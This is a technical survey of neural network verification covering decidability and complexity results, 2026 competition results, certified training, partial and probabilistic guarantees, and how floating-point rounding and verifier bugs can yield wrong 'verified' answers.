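Even if branch and bound can run forever on a sigmoid network, another algorithm might always finish. A problem is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects whether verifying such networks is decidable to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers is true, provided it uses only addition, multiplication and order. He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function.

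An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also decide verification for sigmoid networks, because y = s(x) is equivalent to y(eˣ + 1) = eˣ. A similar equation describes tanh.

For the converse, Isac and colleagues also need a less common activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, the logarithms in the three functions combine to give

s⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

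A verification query can express the inverse functions, since a = s⁻¹(x) means x = s(a). With logarithms, it can also express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. An algorithm that verified every network with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU would therefore solve Tarski's problem. This argument does not cover networks without NLReLU, so verification with only sigmoid and tanh might be decidable even if Tarski's problem is not.

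In 1996, Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that Tarski's problem is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture holds. This conjecture in number theory states that if n real numbers have no linear relation with rational coefficients, then some n of those numbers and their exponentials have no polynomial relation with rational coefficients. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, June 2026) gives a new proof of decidability that still relies on the conjecture. *Verisig* (2018) applies the 1996 result to sigmoid networks. It also shows, without assuming the conjecture, that verification is decidable for networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on their weights.

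The difficulty is testing exact equality, because computing more digits eventually separates two different numbers but never confirms that two expressions are equal. Macintyre and Wilkie used the conjecture to get an algorithm that tests whether an equation with exponentials has a solution.

Allowing a small tolerance avoids this difficulty. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, consider verification with a tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region, and "no" if no input brings it within 2δ. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GeLU and many other activation functions, even in networks with six neurons per layer. In this sense it is no harder than exact verification of ReLU networks, which is also NP-complete.

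### What NP-completeness means for verification

The termination proof gives no useful time limit, since 100 unstable neurons already allow about 10³⁰ sign patterns. We can use complexity theory to ask whether a better algorithm could always avoid such a search. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, given suitable evidence.

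Deciding whether a property of a ReLU network has a counterexample is in NP, because running the network once is enough to check a proposed counterexample. Katz and colleagues showed in their Reluplex paper that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. The complementary problem, proving that no counterexample exists, is coNP-complete.

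One translation, which Soltanalian gives, is simple enough to show in full. Take any graph, and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each node. For each edge between nodes i and j, add two ReLUs:

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The output g is the sum over all edges. With the other inputs fixed, g is a convex function of each input, so it is highest when that input is 0 or 1. The maximum of g therefore occurs at some assignment of zeros and ones to the inputs. Such an assignment divides the nodes into two groups, and g equals the number of edges between them. Finding the division with the most such edges is the MaxCut problem, which is NP-hard. An algorithm that quickly decided every property "g is below t" would also solve MaxCut quickly.

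For three nodes all joined to each other, at most two edges can run between the groups, so the maximum of g is 2. The triangle relaxation lets each edge contribute 1, so its bound is 3. To prove "g is below 2.5", branch and bound with this relaxation needs six cases, one for each order of the three inputs. For larger graphs, the bound before any splitting is always the number of edges.

### How simple a network can be and still be hard

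Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, set out the conditions of the earlier theorems. The result of Katz and colleagues holds for one hidden layer but any number of outputs. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, needed only one output but any number of layers. They also showed that the problem is hard to approximate. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved hardness for very simple networks.

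Froese, Grillo and Skutella combined the two restrictions by studying networks with one hidden layer and one output. Their theorem holds for every input set that contains an open set, such as a small ball. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the ReLU layer rather than from a cleverly chosen input set.

Bournez and colleagues show that verification is NP-complete even for narrow networks, with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. They also study networks that run repeatedly on their own output, as happens when a neural network controls a system step by step. With no limit on the number of steps, such a network can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether it ever reaches a forbidden state.

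That last result depends on no unproved assumption. NP-completeness is also proved, but it rules out an algorithm that is fast on every instance only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved.

### Few inputs help only up to a point

With few inputs, most sign patterns never occur. If a network has two inputs, each neuron in the first layer changes sign along a line, and 100 lines divide the plane into at most 5,051 regions. A verifier could list these regions and solve one linear program in each, instead of considering 2¹⁰⁰ patterns. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions is at most proportional to n^(hd), which is polynomial in n for fixed d and h.

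Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, asked whether the number of inputs, d, must appear in the exponent of n. A running time such as 2ᵈ·n³ would be much better than nᵈ when d is moderate. They proved that no such algorithm exists under a standard assumption, and that listing the regions is essentially the best general method.

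This running-time result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "A or B or not C", is satisfied. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Froese and colleagues show that deciding whether a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even with a single input, if the depth is unlimited. They also prove that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time bounding method can guarantee that its bound is at most, say, ten times the true maximum.

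### Random noise does not remove the difficulty

Hard examples might depend on exact coincidences between weights, which a little noise would destroy. This is roughly what happens with the simplex method for linear programs, which is slow on some specially built problems but fast on average after small random changes to them. Soltanalian tested whether the same could hold for ReLU verification by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias and rounding the results.

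The proof starts from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and builds a network with four ReLUs per clause. The network's maximum is (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. A difference of one clause changes this maximum by only 1/3, which could be too small to detect. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment fully satisfies from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied.

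With the threshold halfway between the two groups, the network's maximum is at least m/60 from the threshold. The total effect of the noise also grows with m, but at the chosen noise level it is smaller than this gap with high probability. The chance that the noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that quickly decided the noisy networks would therefore also distinguish the formulas.

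The theorem holds for networks with one hidden layer, where each neuron has at most three inputs. It assumes that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time with a small chance of error. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.0005, while the original weights range up to 1. A verifier might therefore still be fast on average under much heavier noise. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

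### How many cases a tighter relaxation saves

A tighter relaxation cannot remove the worst case for every network, but it can greatly shorten some searches. Mao and colleagues compare relaxations by the largest number of final cases that any order of splitting can produce. Their version of branch and bound looks for exact bounds, so it closes a case only if it can guarantee that the bound is exact. Relaxing each neuron separately guarantees this once every neuron in the case is stable. The strongest layer-wise relaxation can guarantee it earlier, when the set of values reaching each layer is convex.

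They prove that the stronger relaxation never needs more cases by this measure. Whenever a search with the strongest layer-wise relaxation finishes, the other verifier can make the same splits and then keep splitting each final case until every neuron is stable. These extra splits can only add cases.

A stronger relaxation can reduce the number of cases exponentially. The network that finds the maximum of d inputs by comparing them one after another has d − 1 unstable ReLUs. Splitting one of them leaves the maximum of d − 1 numbers, which relaxations of single neurons still cannot bound exactly, so the search ends with 2^(d−1) cases, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. The strongest layer-wise relaxation needs one case, and the number of inequalities it uses grows linearly with d.

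Deciding a property can take far fewer cases than finding an exact bound. With three inputs between 0 and 1, single-neuron relaxations need four cases to find the exact bound, but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.9 without any splits, which proves "the maximum is below 2". For decisions, too, a tighter relaxation never needs more cases if both verifiers make the same splits, because it closes every case that the looser one closes. But many verifiers use their bounds to choose the next split, so the two may make different splits.

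### Why typical runs can be much shorter

A hardness theorem proves that difficult instances exist, but they may not come up in practice. The robust MNIST classifier of Tjeng and colleagues had an average of about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, which allows about 10³⁶ sign patterns, yet their exact solver finished on every test image. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs, the formula for the number of regions gives about 10⁵¹. Bunel and colleagues' best method still decided almost all of the properties within an hour each.

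The searches are short because a positive bound settles a case and all its subcases at once. This happens near the top of the tree if the lowest margin is large compared with the relaxation error. The MaxCut networks have the opposite structure, since their bound before splitting depends only on the number of edges, while the true maximum depends on how the edges are arranged. Ordinary training does not aim to produce this structure, but no theorem guarantees that it won't.

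A network's size is also a poor guide to how long a run takes. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, β-CROWN needed far fewer branches to decide properties of the Deep network than of the Base network, even though the Deep network has more ReLUs.

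## How often do verifiers fail to answer, and what does that leave open?

In the 2026 competition, the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances on the main track and left 6.2% open. An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. The open share is much higher for some kinds of network, and even a few percent can leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust.

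### Thirteen tools with equal budgets

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Whoever proposes a benchmark (a set of related instances) sets its time limits, and the rules cap their total at six hours. Each property therefore gets little time: 20 seconds for the sentence classifiers, 100 seconds for the CIFAR-100 image classifiers and 116 seconds for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks.

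A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. Guessing raises the expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right, so developers have good reason to make their tools return "unknown" in doubtful cases.

The table lists the four tools that settled the most instances on the main track. The last column includes wrong answers, one of which came from α,β-CROWN.

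| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Total settled | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 6.2% |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 7.9% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 20.6% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 21.8% |

Vibecheck was new in 2026, and its developers wrote it with an AI coding agent. CORA, the seventh tool by this count, settled 1,776 instances, just over half. Its count is lower partly because it has results on only 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

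The extended track contains the benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants voted to include in the main track. α,β-CROWN settled all 245 instances in the extended track, which lowers its share of unsettled instances across both tracks to 5.8%.

These counts are a poor measure of progress from year to year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances on the main track. That track had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. On the 2026 versions of the original 16, α,β-CROWN settled 2,615 instances, so almost all of the increase from 2025 to 2026 comes from the eight additional benchmarks. Some of the 16 also changed between the two years. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress.

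The original runs on the aircraft networks' properties took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds.

### Where the open instances are

Five benchmarks account for 190 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN did not settle. On 13 others, it settled everything.

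| Benchmark | Instances | Verified | Falsified | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA's image classifiers | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| The other 19 | 2,533 | 1,541 | 973 | 19 |

Several of these benchmarks are hard by design. The vision transformer benchmark excludes images that plain CROWN could easily verify and images on which a PGD attack succeeded. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks also exclude images that plain CROWN could verify. The sentence classifiers, by contrast, lower the overall open share. They supply 1,080 instances, almost a third of the main track, and α,β-CROWN settled all of them. Without them, its open share would be 9.1% instead of 6.2%. The 6.2% therefore applies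 to this mix of problems, and there is no reason to expect the same rate on another network.

A verifier that leaves few properties open overall can also leave open a large share of those that may be true. On CORA's benchmark, which allows an average of 30 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN left only 16% of the 180 properties open. But it refuted 127 and proved fewer than half of the remaining 53.

Here too, a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty. The main track's networks range from about 100 parameters to the 138 million of VGGNet-16, an image classifier. α,β-CROWN verified all 18 properties of VGGNet-16, although some of these let only a single pixel change. The vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN could not settle 77 of their 200 properties. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign classifiers, whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, although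 α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of 45. Four tools settled all 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

### Why a run ends without an answer

Verifiers most often fail to answer because they run out of time, but there are other reasons. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how long various verifiers took on a benchmark with a 900-second limit. More than half of the inconclusive results came near the time limit, but almost a third came within the first few seconds. The paper concludes that many verifiers simply reject a large number of instances, and more time would not help with those.

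Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified, because standard implementations of bound propagation keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, adapt two methods from the training of large models to spread these matrices over several processors. This allows larger networks but does not tighten the relaxation.

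A timeout is not evidence that a property is false. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses instances that are robust by construction, and verifiers still time out on some of them. The paper also looks for features that predict timeouts, including the share of unstable neurons and the "effective gradient dimension", roughly the number of input directions to which the margin is sensitive. The two can matter in combination. Seven instances in an older benchmark could be certified by at most two verifiers each. All seven had an effective dimension above 1,000, more than twice the highest value in an MNIST benchmark.

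The way a network is written also affects whether a verifier can give an answer. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen rewrote existing networks so that stable neurons became unstable but each network still computed the same function. The benchmark has 120 instances, some of which use the original networks. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all of them. SuperSimple, the baseline that doesn't split, found all 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 of the 96 true properties.

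### Transformers and language models

The products in attention layers make transformers harder to bound than ReLU networks. The competition's vision transformers are tiny by current standards, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. They classify about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values in each layer, with a simpler operation.

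Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 of these properties as verified, although it settled fewer than half as many instances overall as α,β-CROWN. Because the proposers had removed images with known counterexamples, other tools were unlikely to find one that would show a "verified" result was wrong.

For language models, some verifiers propagate zonotopes instead of boxes. A zonotope is the set of all points

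c + β₁g₁ + … + βₚgₚ,

where c is its centre, the vectors g₁ to gₚ are fixed, and each β varies between −1 and 1. Two neurons that depend on the same part of the input share the same β, so their connection survives. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains for the verifier CORA, linear layers transform a zonotope exactly. For a nonlinear layer, CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval that contains the error.

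The max network, f = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), shows how this works. On the unit square, x₁ = 0.5 + 0.5β₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.5β₂. The ReLU's input is then z = 0.5β₁ − 0.5β₂, and its output lies within 1/4 of z/2 + 1/4. Adding x₂ gives

f = 0.75 + 0.25β₁ + 0.25β₂ + 0.25β₃,

where β₃ stands for the error. The largest possible value is 1.5, the same bound as from the triangle relaxation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters and 12 transformer layers, to show that its most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the vectors that represent the text. Bounding the rates of change of all 50,257 token scores would take too much computation, so the method builds its zonotope for only some of them. At a radius of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples.

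These certificates are weaker than proofs because the method relies on a safety multiplier chosen by experiment. With a multiplier of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the samples, but some certificates were unsound. With a multiplier of 2, no unsound certificate appeared in 450 tests on GPT-2 and a much smaller language model. That is good evidence of soundness, but it does not rule out unsound certificates in further tests.

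Verifiers for larger models are at an early stage. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a September 2026 proposal by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, subtitled "Towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models". An abstract domain is a family of sets, such as boxes or zonotopes, that a verifier can pass through a network.

### Certified accuracy is a lower limit

Researchers usually summarise the results of many robustness queries in one number, certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, define it as the share of test inputs for which the network is provably robust within the chosen radius. An image counts as a failure whether the verifier finds a counterexample or times out. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly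 everywhere within the radius.

The gap between the two can be large. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers, using a standard convolutional architecture called CNN-7 and a wider version of it. He then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. The last column of the table gives the range from the certified accuracy to the sum of certified accuracy and timeouts.

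| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 34.60–35.92% |
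| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 27.81–30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 28.35–32.36% |

The upper ends assume that the network correctly classifies the unmodified version of every timed-out image. This should hold because Kaulen and colleagues require the output to match the image's true label throughout the box, which includes the unmodified image. If the network misclassifies that image, the image is a counterexample to robustness. Running the network once is enough to find it, so such an image should never cause a timeout. If a few did, the true value would still lie within the range.

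At radius 2/255, CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's, but their ranges of possible robust accuracy overlap, so we can't tell from these data which network is more robust. If none of CNN-7's timed-out images were robust, the wide network would overtake it if 577 of its own 1,433 timed-out images were robust. If the same share of timed-out images were robust for both networks, the wide network would be ahead only if that share exceeded about 74%.

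The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, but the ranking there is more secure. If both networks in a pair have the same share of robust images among their timeouts, CNN-7 is ahead at radius 8/255 and the wide network is ahead on Tiny ImageNet, whatever that share is.

Nobody knows what share of the undecided images are robust. In the MNIST experiment by Tjeng and colleagues, most of the images that an attack and an older bound left undecided were robust at the smallest radius, but roughly two in five were not robust at the largest. Those shares may not apply to the images in the table, because a much more thorough search found no counterexamples for them.

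A robustness rate that leaves out timeouts can differ from the rate over all queries. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses α,β-CROWN to check whether small parts of a network explain its behaviour robustly. It allows 45 seconds of branch and bound per query and reports robustness only for the cases that the verifier decided. In its main experiments, timeouts ranged from 1% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 5% on TaxiNet, an aircraft taxiing task. With 5% timeouts, a reported rate of 80% would mean a rate between 76% and 81% over all queries. The decided cases are not a random sample, since verifiers tend to time out when the margin is small compared with the relaxation error.

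More computing time narrows the range, but often not by much. Kaulen and colleagues compared limits of 1,000 and 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and found the same best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. For one training method at radius 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

### Training a network so that bounds suffice

A developer who can still change the network has another way to reduce timeouts. Certified training includes the verifier's bound in the training objective. For a classifier with two classes, the usual loss at an input with margin m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which falls as the margin rises. Suppose an image has a margin of 3, PGD finds a nearby input with a margin of 1, and interval bound propagation gives a lower bound of −1 over the whole box. The three losses are:

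- 0.05 for the unmodified image (the clean loss);
- 0.31 for the input from PGD (the adversarial loss);
- 1.31 for the interval bound (the verified loss).

The true worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the verified loss. Training on the adversarial loss improves the network on the inputs the attack finds, but the interval bound may remain negative. Training on the verified loss raises that bound, and if it becomes positive, it proves that this image is robust without any splitting.

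Using only the verified loss would penalise the network for errors of the relaxation as well as for its own. Most methods therefore mix losses. MTL-IBP, the method behind all six networks in the table, uses

α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. With α = 0.1, the loss in the example is 0.41. Another method, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around an input that PGD has found. The resulting loss is not a valid bound for the whole region, but it doesn't need to be, because a verifier checks the trained network separately.

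Kaulen and colleagues report that interval bounds, though loose, still give the best results in training. The trained network only has to be easy to verify, and a stronger verifier with tighter bounds can check it afterwards.

Networks from certified training are generally far less accurate on ordinary images than conventionally trained ones, and a larger radius widens this gap. In the table, CNN-7 classifies 83.54% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly at radius 2/255 but only 57.19% at 8/255. Developers can recover some accuracy by giving the verified loss less weight, but verification then takes more computation. At radius 2/255, the wide network has slightly higher standard accuracy than CNN-7 and more than twice as many timeouts.

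Kaulen and colleagues studied this trade-off by automatically tuning several methods and comparing the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy each could reach. SABR generally did best where standard accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave the strongest guarantees at small radii. At radius 8/255, the methods differed little, and plain interval training from 2018 was still among the best when standard accuracy mattered most. Tuning also improved the older methods considerably, so some of the progress reported in earlier papers came from comparing new methods with poorly tuned older ones.

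Published certified accuracies may also be higher than the same networks would achieve on new images, because researchers commonly tune their training settings on the test images they use for the final result. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were always worse. They suggest that future work should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images.

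### What an unfinished run still proves

A verifier that stops early can still leave useful results. For the max network, proving "f is below 1.2" by splitting the input box took three splits. If the verifier stops after two, the upper bounds on the unit square are:

```
x2
1.0  +------------+------------+
     |            |  f <= 1.25 |
     |            |    open    |
0.5  | f <= 1.17  +------------+
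     |   proved   |  f <= 1.00 |
     |            |   proved   |
0.0  +------------+------------+

x1 = 0           0.5          1.0
```

The property is still undecided, but the largest of the three bounds holds on the whole square, so the run has proved a weaker property, "f is below 1.3". Such a bound may be enough for a controller or a system that predicts a quantity. It is usually less helpful for a classifier, because a margin above −0.05 does not rule out a change of label.

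More time usually improves the bound. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, recorded the search trees of α,β-CROWN on five networks. In 96.6% to 99.9% of the steps from a case to one of its children, the bound did not get worse. The exceptions occur because the program searches for new slopes in each case and may find less suitable ones. Ren and colleagues used this pattern to split several neurons at once and skip the cases in between, which cut the average verification time by 17% to 30%. However, we cannot tell from the pattern how many more splits an unfinished run would need.

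If a verifier fails to answer, a user can reduce the radius until it succeeds. A proof for one radius also covers every smaller one. On a box around (0.5, 0.5) with radius ε, the triangle relaxation gives the bound f ≤ 0.5 + 2ε, while the true maximum is 0.5 + ε. Without splitting, the verifier proves "f is below 1.2" for every radius below 0.35, although the property holds for every radius below 0.7. The result is a full proof within its radius, but it does not imply that a counterexample exists just outside.

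*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) defines a method's certified radius as the largest radius the method can prove, and finds it by repeatedly halving the range of candidates on a logarithmic scale. Starting from a range of 10⁻¹² to 100, twelve halvings locate the radius to within about 1%. A certified radius can be too small to be useful. For GRUs, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step, the median radius at distance 1,024 along the sequence was less than a twenty-thousandth of the radius at distance 1, even though the method proved a positive radius for every document.

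A verifier that gives no answer for the whole input set may still prove the original property on **part of the input set**, such as three quarters of the square in the drawing. A system could rely on the network there and use a fallback, such as a simpler controller, for the remaining quarter. This is practical when the network has few inputs and the parts are boxes. If the verifier splits neurons instead, the proved parts have complicated shapes, and it is hard to measure how much of the input set they cover. Partial coverage also gives little protection against an attacker, who can choose an input from the unproved part.

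If inputs to the example are spread evenly over the square, the probability of a violation is at most 25%, because a violation could only occur in the open quarter. The true probability is zero. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) build a verifier on this idea in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*. Their program splits the input set into boxes and separately adds up the probabilities of those where the property always holds and those where it always fails. The remaining boxes account for the uncertainty, which shrinks as the program splits them further.

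Such a program can also decide properties that are themselves about probabilities. One example is a fairness condition requiring a hiring network's probability of a "yes" for disadvantaged applicants to be at least 80% of its probability for advantaged ones. On a set of probability questions about the ACAS Xu networks, Boetius and colleagues' program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool.

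These probability bounds are certain if the assumed distribution of inputs is correct, but they do not rule out violations. A property can fail at some inputs even if the probability of meeting one is only one in a million, and an attacker looks for those inputs.

Sampling is much faster but gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. If 10,000 independent random inputs contain no violation, the probability of a violation is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but an unlucky sample could have missed a higher rate. Boetius and colleagues call methods of this kind "probably sound". Two tools in the 2026 competition, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method called conformal prediction. NNV's developers say the method scales better to large networks and input sets but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

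## Can a "verified" answer be wrong?

Even if a verification method is sound on paper, a "verified" answer can be wrong for several reasons, each of which needs its own remedy. The verifier rounds numbers as it computes, its code may contain bugs, and the deployed network does not compute exactly the function that the proof describes.

### Rounding inside the verifier

A tiny rounding error can change the verifier's answer if it moves the bound across zero. Suppose a verifier computes an upper bound U on the output f by adding three contributions of 0.3334. The exact total is 1.0002. For the property "f is below 1", the bound L = 1 − U is then −0.0002, so the property remains undecided. But if the computer keeps only three decimal places, it stores each contribution as 0.333. The total becomes 0.999, L becomes 0.001, and the verifier answers "verified".

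Most verifiers use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision gives about 7 significant decimal digits and double precision about 16. Each rounding error is small, but bounding a large network can take millions of operations, and the errors can add up. The error can also be large compared with the result when very large numbers almost cancel.

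Verifiers that call a general-purpose solver have another source of error. The solver stops once it cannot improve its solution by more than a set tolerance, often around one millionth, so the minimum it reports can be slightly above the true one. Solvers also accept solutions that violate the constraints by less than a tolerance. This is less dangerous for proofs, because it enlarges the set over which the solver minimises, but it can produce spurious counterexamples.

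Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They first targeted MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, using MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that they could not alter during the attack. They looked for images that MIPVerify could only just prove robust, with the lowest margin barely above zero. They then found another image within the permitted radius of such an image that the network, when run, assigned to a different class. Changing one pixel by less than a millionth made the network's scores fluctuate irregularly. No ReLU changed sign, so the fluctuation came from rounding alone.

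Jia and Rinard's second target was CROWN. They let the attacker also choose the network's architecture and weights, and constructed networks for which CROWN gave wrong results. This could matter to a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

The MIPVerify experiment does not show that the solver was wrong about the exact network, because it does not separate errors in the verifier from errors in the deployed network. If the true lowest margin was a tiny positive number, the proof was correct, and only the rounded computation in the running network crossed zero.

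Zombori and colleagues attacked the solver's arithmetic more directly in 2021, with a network designed to cause numerical errors during verification. Szász and colleagues later ran several verifiers on it. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all use some form of optimisation, certified images that were not robust. DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, did not make this mistake, and neither did β-CROWN or GCP-CROWN in double precision. Rounding can still cause errors in bound propagation, as the CROWN attack shows.

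### Rounding in the safe direction

A verifier can protect its bounds from rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which is called outward rounding. In the example with three decimal places, each contribution becomes 0.334 and the total becomes 1.002. The bound L is then −0.002, so the verifier correctly leaves the property undecided.

Outward rounding makes the bounds slightly looser, but the resulting interval always contains the exact result. Szász and colleagues prove that, for sums, this holds whatever order the verifier adds the terms in. DeepPoly and DeepZ have this kind of protection built in. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT's developers say that their tool maintains floating-point soundness on ordinary processors. They do not say the same of its faster mode on graphics processors.

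Outward rounding is harder to add to a general-purpose solver. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that exact or conservative mixed-integer solvers existed but performed poorly, and that nobody had applied them to neural networks.

For linear programs, a verifier can instead recompute the bound after the solver has finished. In the dual calculation for the max network, any multiplier μ between 0 and 1 gives a valid upper bound, and μ = 0.5 gives the tightest one. If a solver returns 0.4999 because of rounding, the two brackets are at most 1 and 0.5001, so the bound is 1.5001, which is slightly loose but still valid. Only this short recalculation needs outward rounding, because the solver's errors don't affect the bound's validity.

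### Bugs in the verifier's code

Careful rounding cannot help if the program computes the wrong formula. Developers usually look for bugs by comparing several verifiers, but this works only if at least one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every property in the vision transformer benchmark as verified, and no other tool could refute any of them. The organisers later found that the results were unsound because of problems with an external solver.

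*SoundnessBench* avoids this dependence on other tools by planting the counterexamples in advance. It contains 26 small networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, with inputs of 10 to 75 numbers. Each network was trained to misclassify chosen inputs by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. The finished networks were then attacked with PGD from 1,000 starting points and with a suite of other attacks. The benchmark keeps only the 206 planted counterexamples that every attack missed.

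A verifier that returns "verified" for one of these 206 properties must contain an error. The table lists the networks on which this happened and the number of false "verified" answers for each tool. Where two numbers appear, the first is for splitting neurons and the second is for splitting the input.

| Network | Planted counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou, 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
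| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

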